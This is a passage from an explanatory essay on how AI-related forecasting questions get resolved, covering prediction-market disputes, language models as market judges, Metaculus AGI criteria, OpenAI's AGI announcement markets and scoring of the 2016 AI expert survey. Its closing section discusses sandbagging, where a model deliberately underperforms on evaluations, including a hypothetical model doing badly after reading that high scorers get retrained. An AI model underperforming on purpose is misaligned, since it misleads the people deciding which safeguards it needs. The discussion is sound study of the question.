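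That penalty is meant to encourage honesty, but UMA scores voters against the result of the vote, so each has a reason to pick the answer they expect others to pick. That answer will usually be the truth when the facts are plain, but when a question depends on a vague word, voters have to guess how others will read it.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Trading exceeded $200 million. Zelenskyy then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't because the pieces didn't match and he wore no tie. People proposed both YES and NO, others challenged both, and UMA token holders finally voted NO. Traders who lost money complained that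 a few large holders controlled the vote and that the interpretation was subjective. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

More evidence would not have settled whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, because everyone could see his clothes and the dispute was over what counts as a suit. A resolver asked to name the "top-ranked AI model" without a leaderboard would have the same problem, because people could disagree about what "top-ranked" means.

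Kalshi resolves its markets internally. Its staff check the outcome against the source named in the contract, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota). Under the terms for its top-model market, Kalshi can start a review "at its sole discretion" and decide the payouts itself if nobody can determine the result. An internal decision is quicker than a vote and makes clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust the exchange. Polymarket and Kalshi can also resolve the same event differently, as they did over whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl. The law firm Steptoe discusses that case in *It's Not on the House*.

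Metaculus's administrators can annul a badly written question, and forecasters then lose only the chance of a score. An exchange that voids a market has to decide how much money each trader gets back, so it has a stronger reason to settle the market as YES or NO.

### Why disputes are rare

Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied 802,863 Polymarket markets that had closed with a result. Records of challenges existed for 529,408 of them. People had challenged the outcome in 1,634, or 0.31%, which is about one market in 320. The rate depended heavily on what the contract used as its source:

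| Source for the result | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated price feed on the blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports results | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment sources, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The lowest and highest rates are based on very few disputes, about three for price feeds and 18 for entertainment. The rate for markets with only a description is much more reliable because it is based on roughly 840 disputes, about half the total. After adjusting for subject and date, Mahrous found that the odds of a dispute were 44% lower for contracts with a freely accessible public source than for those with no identifiable source. If that holds for AI markets, Kalshi's later decision to name LMArena in the rule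 should make disputes less likely.

The 0.31% average is weak evidence that questions about the best AI model or a politician's suit were clear, because it mostly reflects questions that hardly anyone could misread. More than 340,000 of the markets in the full sample were about whether a cryptocurrency would go up or down in a 15-minute window, and many others were about sports scores.

A challenge also puts money at risk. Suppose a challenger must post a $500 bond, which she loses if the vote goes against her, and she gives herself a 60% chance of winning. If she has $200 riding on the result, her expected gain is 0.6 × $200 = $120 and her expected loss is 0.4 × $500 = $200, so she should not challenge, even though she thinks the proposed outcome is wrong. With $2,000 at stake, her expected gain rises to $1,200 and she should challenge. Consistent with this, disputed markets made up 0.31%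 of markets with records but 8.6% of the trading volume, so the average disputed market was about 28 times as large as the average market. In the full sample, half of all markets attracted less than about $3,500.

A market can also resolve to a definite answer when its question is unclear. In Mahrous's sample, 99.6% of markets resolved to one side or the other, while Metaculus has historically closed about 8% of its questions without an answer. Part of the gap comes from Polymarket's many price and sports questions, and part probably comes from the pressure to pay somebody. Nobody has grounds to dispute a tie-break by alphabetical order, because the rule is clear, but alphabetical order has nothing to do with which model is better.

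Researchers disagree about how much the wording matters. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked which had been disputed. The models' accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting news reports, and that clear wording is not decisive.

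That conclusion goes too far, because a pattern can exist even if a model fails to detect it. Mahrous compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same subject, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. Contracts with a clause for unusual cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those without one, probably because people add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with such a clause, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. These results don't prove that better wording would have prevented the disputes, and they are of little use for predicting whether a particular market will be disputed. Even among the 5% of markets with the highest predicted risk in Mahrous's model, only about 1.7% ended in a dispute.

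### Language models as judges

Token votes are slow and Kalshi's committee can't review thousands of markets a day, so researchers have tested whether language models could settle markets instead. Wen and colleagues took 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had reached a final result. They told five models to search the web for information from before the decision and to apply each market's rules. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

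DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88.0%, and the two versions of GPT-4o in 78.4% and 71.4%. These figures are high for markets that had been disputed, but they measure agreement with UMA, so a model lost a point for judging a case correctly when the token holders had misjudged it. The researchers also relied on an instruction to exclude later information, so a model may sometimes have found a report of the decision it was supposed to reproduce.

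Kota gave three models the same search results for each of 1,189 Kalshi questions, excluding anything published more than a day after the resolution date. The official answer was NO for 59% of the questions, so always answering NO would have been 59% accurate. The best single model, DeepSeek V3, was 82.4% accurate. Combining the three models' answers, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy only to 83.4%.

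Three models that were each right 82% of the time would have reached about 91% accuracy by majority vote if their mistakes had been independent, but these models tended to get the same questions wrong. When they debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any of the three alone. Kota attributes the drop to models giving up correct answers after confident models argued against them.

The models did best where the facts are well recorded. They were right on more than 92% of sports and financial questions but on less than 67% of those about cryptocurrency or companies. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. That implies they were right on about 71% of the rest, which Kota would send to a human. The test included the small GPT-5 Nano and the older Llama 3.3, so current models would probably do better. FutureSearch's resolver, which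 ran on a stronger model, made far fewer errors, though its questions had already been screened for ambiguity.

Kota's plan to pass uncertain cases to a person works only if the models detect the uncertainty. Three models might all read the short rule for Kalshi's April market as referring to LMArena's leaderboard, look up the winner and answer with high confidence. They could well be right about what Kalshi intended, even though the rule doesn't specify that leaderboard.

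An AI resolver also needs reliable evidence, and the platforms' own pages may not provide it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* reports that AI-written timelines on Polymarket linked to Associated Press articles that don't exist. One timeline had the politician Josh Shapiro losing a reelection bid in July 2025 and winning it that September. Polymarket shows the timelines as background and doesn't settle markets with them, but an AI resolver that searches the web for evidence could still find them.

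## Whether AI has become generally intelligent: criteria that age

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. People disagree about which work counts and which person to compare the system with, and no leaderboard can settle either question. The software researcher Andy Matuschak writes in his notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it did at least as well as a well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks.

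Metaculus has tried to avoid the disagreement by using lists of tests. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020), a user of the site, asked when one system would be able to pass four tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened that August and now has four harder ones. Both questions require a "unified" system, so a bundle of separate programs doesn't count. The system must be able to explain its answers, for example, or describe what it is doing during a game.

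| Question | Test | What AI has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a conversation test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest has ended; GPT-4.5 passed a short test of a similar kind in 2025 |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 scored high enough in 2023 |
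| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Still outstanding in February 2026 |
| General | Pass a two-hour conversation test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine | Probably unmet in October 2025 |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car | Probably still unmet; it takes a robot |
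| General | Average at least 90% on multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in 2024 |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report this benchmark |

Metaculus's harder question on general AI was still open in early December 2026, when about 1,900 forecasters put the date at 15 April 2030. The most likely reason for the wait is the requirement to assemble a model car. Metaculus would accept a single demonstration, or a "sufficiently similar" one, but a language model can't assemble the car without robotic hardware.

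### Tests that nobody can run as written

In the Loebner contest, judges exchanged typed messages with people and programs and tried to tell which was which. The silver prize was for a program that could fool them, and nobody ever won it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the silver prize is the hardest of the four tests for weakly general AI because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. But the contest last ran in 2019, in a very different format. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed as ambiguous in March 2025.

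The weakly general question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type that would win" the prize, so Metaculus can accept a substitute. Its administrators have clarified that they read the criterion as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, judged that GPT-4.5 had passed this test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). His evidence was probably an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The judges were students and paid online participants, so a strict resolver could say they were not well informed.

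A better-informed judge can easily identify the machine by asking for something that most people would happily do but the model's developer forbids, and watching for a refusal. A model can therefore fail because of its developer's policy, however well it converses.

Forecasters seem to have expected a lenient ruling. In October 2025, the forecast date for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. The date for the weakly general question, which requires a conversation test and three other things, was 17 October 2027, 19 months earlier. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap makes little sense unless many of them thought Metaculus would accept an easier conversation for the weakly general question.

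GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT math, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016, but copies of the criteria differ on whether the system may have seen the exam before. Some allow fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and others don't mention a limit. Developers don't publish their training data, and a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten. If the limit applies, the resolver couldn't check whether a model qualified, even if it got every answer right.

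Winograd schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Mollick credits GPT-3 with passing this test, which looks too generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and 78% on Winogrande, a larger and harder set that the criteria give as an example. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande. Later models have very probably passed 90%, but few people still check because the test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

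### One old video game

By Mollick's count in February 2026, the only remaining test was Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground maze and can go a long time without scoring. Specialized programs explored the whole first level years ago, but they used far more than 100 hours of practice and could do nothing else.

In his tally, three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each passed one of the other three tests. The question requires one system to pass every test, so strictly speaking there has been less progress than the tally suggests. In practice, a current model could very likely pass both the exam and the schemas, but that would still leave the game.

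Companies have little reason to run this test, because skill at an Atari game doesn't help sell a model the way a high score on a popular coding benchmark does. Games are also hard for general models. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast that gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. That left about a 20% chance that models would fall short, even though they had long since mastered the SAT.

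A question that requires four tests can't resolve until a system has passed the last one, and somebody has to run it. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a capable system will exist by the end of 2027 but sees only a 50% chance that anyone will have publicly tested it by then. Her probability that the question will have resolved is

0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%

so her median date falls after 2027. Anyone who reads it as the date when she expects the capability will think her much more skeptical than she is.

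The delay can affect other forecasts. In October 2025 Metaculus users estimated that the first superintelligent AI would follow "weak AGI" by 32.8 months. If nobody tests an AI on the game until 2030, the measured interval will be too short, or even negative, and AI will appear to have made a sudden leap.

### Passing every test without being general

One critic of the weakly general criteria pointed out that somebody could train an ordinary language model further on exam problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. A single network would do all three and could explain its reasoning, so it would count as unified. But the extra training would not help it with other tasks, and might make it worse at them. Requiring a unified system rules out a bundle of separate programs, but still allows a system trained narrowly for the test.

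None of the four tests requires a system to learn an unfamiliar job, remember what it did last week or finish a month-long project. Most people would expect a generally intelligent system to be able to do all three.

The harder question is more difficult to pass this way, because two hours of open conversation can cover any topic. Its bigger weakness is that it could resolve too late. Software that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would transform the economy, yet the question would stay open until an AI system had built the car. Forecasters who expect that kind of software in 2028 and capable robots in 2032 should answer 2032.

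### What a moving date can show

The criteria have also changed. The title of the weakly general question now uses the term "weakly general AI", but the page stored by Metaculus shows that its web address still contains "artificial general intelligence". Older copies of the criteria define "an artificial general intelligence", while newer ones use similar tests to define an "AI system". This correction was sensible, but early forecasters answered a question labelled as being about AGI.

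The tests for the harder question also changed after it opened on 23 August 2020. The paper that introduced its 57-subject exam came out that September, and the criteria describe the car kit as "circa-2021", so at least some of the current tests must have been added later. The criteria now link to a copy of the kit's assembly guides archived in January 2025, which suggests that someone repaired the link more recently. Replacing a dead link is harmless, but adding tests is a serious case of criteria drift.

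Even so, there is a good argument for keeping an imperfect definition once it is established. If everyone forecasts "AGI" by their own definition, nobody can tell whether a new date reflects a new view of AI or a different definition. Keeping the same tests at least makes the dates comparable.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
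| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| December 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

Between February and October 2025, forecasters pushed their predicted date for general AI back by more than three years. By December 2026 the date had returned to within two weeks of the February 2025 prediction, so the remaining wait had shrunk from about five years to three years and four months. These figures show how opinion changed, whether or not the Ferrari is a good test of intelligence.

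Some of the movement may come from newcomers, since the group of forecasters grew from 1,499 to about 1,900 over that period. Forecast dates also tend to move later when no AI passes the test. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to pass a test in any given month, with a median wait of two years, will still say "two years" a year later if no AI has passed it. The estimated date for weakly general AI followed much the same pattern, at two years away in December 2024 and again in October 2025, although the Metaculus figure was under 20 months in August. A later date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has become more pessimistic about AI.

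Dates from different questions are not comparable. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for "AGI" was 2027 on one question and 2033 on another.

### When an announcement is enough

Some markets don't use tests. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces a Kalshi market with "achieve" in its title, but the rule pays YES if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the end of 2029. OpenAI itself is the source for verifying the outcome. In April 2026 the price implied a 44% chance of an announcement by that deadline and a 15% chance of one before 2027. As with OpenAI's risk ratings, traders have to predict the company's incentives as well as its technology.

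Another Kalshi market covers every company. According to the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company's announcement must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. These rules prevent most arguments about wording, but they don't require the claim to be true or the company to be a leading one. A private company qualifies if at least two of the listed news outlets have covered its finances or profile. Traders put the chance at 71% before 2030, which is a forecast that at least one fairly well-known company will claim to have achieved AGI.

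OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested the wording of both rules. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

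According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), Astra "qualifies as AGI" in Brockman's view. Another headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), kept to Brockman's phrase. A resolver who relied on the first report might rule YES, while one who read the transcript should probably rule NO, because Brockman did not say that OpenAI had achieved AGI and declined to when a reporter invited him to. A NO ruling is fairly clear under the any-company rule. The shorter rule for OpenAI doesn't define an announcement, so a trader could argue that welcoming people to the AGI era was one.

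### The panel that was to decide

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and for several years its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were set to end if OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies' documents defined the term. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To resolve a forecast using this definition, even a clairvoyant would have to ask which work counts as economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most".

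In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete criterion. According to The Information, which described the agreement a year later, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is an odd proxy for general intelligence, because a very successful advertising business might meet the threshold. The criterion also leaves room for dispute, since someone must judge whether a system is able to earn that much before it has done so.

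Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI and Microsoft then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

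The expert panel resembled a Metaculus Resolution Council. It was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI judge its own claim, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft to lose. But the announcement didn't include the panel members' names or the test they would apply. The experts would have had to decide for themselves what AGI meant, with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

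Those terms no longer apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. The new terms, which OpenAI also published, don't mention AGI or a panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was no longer in force. They were interpreting a single phrase, but Brockman's answer in September supports their conclusion.

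Before April, declaring AGI would have started a formal review and put Microsoft's income at risk, so OpenAI had to be ready to defend the claim. Now it can use the term freely, and Siegler argues that "AGI" has become marketing. Traders who had assumed that a panel would review any such claim should have raised their estimates of the probability of an announcement in April, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

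### How the dates reach readers

People who quote these forecasts often leave out what is being forecast. The Information reported that bets on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year. The article correctly says "announcing", but it presents the bets as clues to when AGI will arrive and describes AGI as a system "as smart as a person", which neither market requires.

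Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a reference page, summarizes the harder Metaculus question as a set of predictions for when "artificial general intelligence will be achieved". It recommends the question as a guide to what informed forecasters think. The conversation, the exams and the car appear only in a stored copy of the question further down the page, so someone who reads just the summary could easily repeat the date as a forecast of human-level AI.

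Blockchain.News named the tests for weakly general AI but reported in its headline that GPT-4.5 was nearing the milestone. By Mollick's count, GPT-4.5 had passed one of the four tests.

The criteria can be stated briefly. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, an explainer that cites both questions, gives the four tests for weakly general AI in a short list. A newspaper could say in one sentence that forecasters expect a system able to pass four tests, including building a model car, by about 2030.

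Some forecasters may not have read the criteria. If so, the median mixes forecasts about the four tests with forecasts about whatever each of the others means by general AI.

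## Whether old predictions came true: scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

Most forecasts about generally intelligent AI cannot be scored yet, but the dates for some predictions about narrower achievements have passed. The best-known set of these predictions appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, the team surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) responded.

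The survey covered 32 milestones, including folding laundry, winning at poker and composing a pop hit. Each respondent got four of them at random, so every forecast comes from a few dozen people at most, and from only 24 for the video game StarCraft 2. Respondents predicted when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try, whether or not any lab wanted to. That makes the milestones hard to judge, because Howard's clairvoyant would know everything that ever happened but not necessarily what a lab could have done if it had tried.

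### Three dates for one essay

Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups' answers should agree, but they often didn't. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent who was asked for years gave a 50% chance that AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high grades within seven years, by 2023. The median respondent who was asked for chances gave 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, by 2036. The paper reported a combined forecast of 2026.

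In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged that AI reached the essay milestone in 2023, the year he says the panel of 352 experts had predicted. He at first found the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". But only 42 people answered the essay question, and presumably about half of them saw the version that produced the 2023 date.

### A score of 0.21

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked which of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023. He counted a task as feasible at a given time if a lab publicly did it within the following year. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, so he scored the forecasts for only the first five and a half.

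He used only the answers given in years. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability on the form, except that he rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. For example, the essay had a 10% chance after two years and 50% after seven, so he counted it as 10%.

By his count, AI had reached ten milestones and missed 22, though he thought the number reached could be anywhere from seven to 15. The researchers' average Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. He calculated that their score would have been 0.26 (0.27 elsewhere in the same post) if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

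The researchers predicted the overall pace well. Levermore estimates that they expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be reached, and ten were. They were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. AI had reached four of the eight that they thought at least as likely as not, and six of the other 24. Giving every milestone a 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22.

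### Three disputed milestones

The milestone was an essay "that would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors", and Levermore ruled that AI had not reached it. He had found no public report of an essay written entirely by AI that got high marks, and a teacher had rated two of ChatGPT's history essays below average. But "would receive" refers to the essay's quality, so nobody needs to have handed one in. When readers pointed to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, he agreed that it could reasonably count but said it had come after his cutoff. Alexander counted the essay as a success, along with Levermore's ten.

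For translation, AI had to do about as well as someone fluent in both languages but "unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages. Levermore again ruled NO, partly because three bilingual friends thought they translated better than AI. One reader had ruled YES after a few tests of ChatGPT. Neither check comes close to covering that range of texts and languages, so the resolver has to guess.

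The StarCraft milestone required AI to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". In 2019 AlphaStar, built by the AI company DeepMind, did better than 99.8% of players, but it didn't beat the very best and didn't work from video. A resolver could still count it if they take "the best" to mean professionals in general, or if they think DeepMind would have closed the gap within a year had it kept trying, since the question was only about feasibility. Levermore first ruled YES and then changed his mind.

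### What a different verdict does to the score

Levermore published the forecast dates and his verdicts, so anyone can recalculate the scores. His rounding rule reproduces his score of 0.21 but gives 0.24 and 0.25 for the shifted forecasts, so he probably treated some of the shifted forecasts differently. The table uses the recalculated figures.

| Verdicts | Milestones reached | Score as forecast | If 1.5 times later | If 1.5 times sooner |
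|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's | 10 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| StarCraft changed to YES | 11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Essay changed to YES | 11 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Essay and translation changed to YES | 12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Python changed to NO | 9 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The StarCraft verdict doesn't affect the researchers' score, because their forecast counted as 50%, which scores the same either way. The essay and translation forecasts each counted as 10%, so changing either verdict to YES raises the score for that forecast from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average by 0.025. If both change, the researchers do slightly worse than someone who always says 50%, and their forecasts look too cautious instead of about right.

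The last row concerns writing simple Python code. Levermore ruled YES, but the system was supposed to be given "only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. The models that could write the code had trained on huge amounts of public code, which included sorting programs. He took "given" to mean what the system receives when someone sets it the task. If "given" also covers training data, the answer is NO and the researchers' score improves.

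Much of this sensitivity comes from the rounding. Drawing a straight line between the essay milestone's 10% and 50% dates gives a forecast of 38% instead of 10%, which makes the score less extreme under either verdict. Doing the same for every milestone gives an overall score of 0.22, and changing both the essay and translation verdicts raises it only to 0.23. The researchers' own dates then still score slightly better than the earlier ones. Someone who scores old forecasts should therefore avoid coarse rounding, especially when the verdicts are in doubt.

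The first version of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave a score of 0.19. Within days he changed the verdict on StarCraft to NO and the verdict on explaining a machine's moves in computer games to YES. Only the second change affected the score. As part of his evidence for the YES verdict, he asked ChatGPT to imagine watching another program play Montezuma's Revenge and to describe what that program was doing. The milestone required an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so a convincing but invented explanation might satisfy it.

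### The 2022 survey

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in summer 2022 and 2,778 in fall 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). To keep the results comparable, they included every milestone from 2016, even those AI seemed to have reached already. The table shows the median forecasts that Alexander compares with his own verdicts.

| Milestone | When AI reached it, according to Alexander | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
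|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

Poker is the clearest case. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series champion, and Alexander reports that all three judges he used for his article ruled that this met the poker milestone. In 2022 the median survey respondent still thought the milestone was five years away.

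The respondents may have had a harder task in mind, since winning the World Series of Poker means surviving a long tournament against a large field, which is not quite what Pluribus did. They may also have seen an old achievement on a list of future ones and assumed that the question must mean something harder. Alexander tests this explanation with five milestones that had not been reached at the time of the survey but that, according to the judges, ChatGPT reached a few months later. Respondents still expected these to take between four and ten years.

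This is good evidence that trick questions don't explain everything, but only if the judges read the milestones correctly. For example, the milestone on factual questions requires AI to find answers online and do better than "an expert on the relevant topic", who may also use the internet. Alexander dates this to 2022, apparently because of ChatGPT, which could not yet search the web and often produced made-up answers. A respondent who read the milestone strictly could reasonably have put it several years away.

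Some respondents may not have known about recent results. Someone who works on computer vision has no particular reason to follow poker programs. But this can't explain the forecasts for things that had not yet happened, such as ChatGPT's abilities.

Careless or off-the-cuff answers explain more. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, including outrunning the fastest people with a bipedal robot, producing a Top 40 song and answering open-ended questions. The researchers probably hadn't worked out a separate estimate for each. They also gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only within 122 years. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the second date should not be later. The gap was also more than 60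 years in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods. AI Impacts staff tested the questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, though answering a question doesn't rule out guessing. The FAQ accepts that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable".

Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds right, such as five for a task of medium difficulty, whatever year it is. The median predicted date moved by three years between 2016 and 2022, halfway between the six years this habit would produce and the zero expected if people had kept to fixed dates. The habit would explain why the same kind of answer looked very accurate after 2016 and very inaccurate after 2022, when several tasks of medium difficulty were months away or already done.

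Off-the-cuff guessing was probably the main cause of the error, with different readings of the milestones adding to it in particular cases. The surveys don't show how much each contributed, because they didn't include a question about whether AI could already do the task. A few respondents answered zero years, but a separate question would have distinguished people who hadn't heard of Pluribus from those who had and didn't think it met the milestone.

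### Forecasts that have come due since

After ChatGPT appeared, the 2023 respondents moved their dates earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and its blog still listed none in May 2026.

Other groups now ask similar questions more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of a panel survey, from April and May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's experts disagreed widely in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

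The ten-year forecasts from the 2016 survey came due in mid-2026. Levermore had left them out because they were not yet due. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that by then AI would be able to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. If an AI system proved a famous old conjecture a few months later, the proof could still count under the survey's definition of feasible, because it would suggest that a lab could have managed it within a year.

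A lenient resolver might therefore rule YES and give the researchers a score of 0.90 on that forecast. But the milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself, and a mathematician would have posed the conjecture long before. A strict resolver could rule NO for that reason, and the same forecast would then score almost perfectly.

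## Whether a model underperformed on purpose: questions about intention

To score the 2016 survey, a resolver had to decide whether AI could do a task. Some newer questions ask whether a model that failed at a task could have done it and deliberately didn't, which researchers call "sandbagging". Sandbagging matters because companies and governments use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, a company could release the model without the necessary safeguards.

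One such question, written in early 2026, asks whether a leading Western AI lab will "confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027". It comes from an unsigned list whose publisher is unknown, so it shows only how someone tried to word a question about intention, and it may not meet any forecasting platform's standards. The author still put effort into it, writing about 400 words of resolution criteria for a 15-word title.

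The title mentions only labs, but the criteria also accept confirmation from four auditors: METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. "By 2027" sounds like a deadline at the start of that year, but the criteria allow until 31 December 2027. Someone who read only the title would probably forecast too low.

### What "unprompted" requires

The criteria exclude cases in which the evaluator told the model to underperform, to act as a sandbagger, or to simulate a scenario in which high scores have bad consequences. To check this, a resolver would need to see the model's full input.

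Suppose the evaluator leaves a memo among the test files saying that developers will retrain any model that scores high, and the model reads it and does badly. The case seems to qualify, because nobody told the model to underperform or to simulate anything. But a strict resolver could treat the memo as a prompt, since the evaluator wrote it.

Researchers don't use the word consistently either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models "deliberately underperform without being explicitly instructed to sandbag". *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites the same study for "spontaneous" scheming that included underperformance. Yet the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that researchers "have yet to detect unprompted sandbagging during evaluations". These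 descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the institute was using a stricter meaning that excludes tests whose setting gives the model a reason to do badly.

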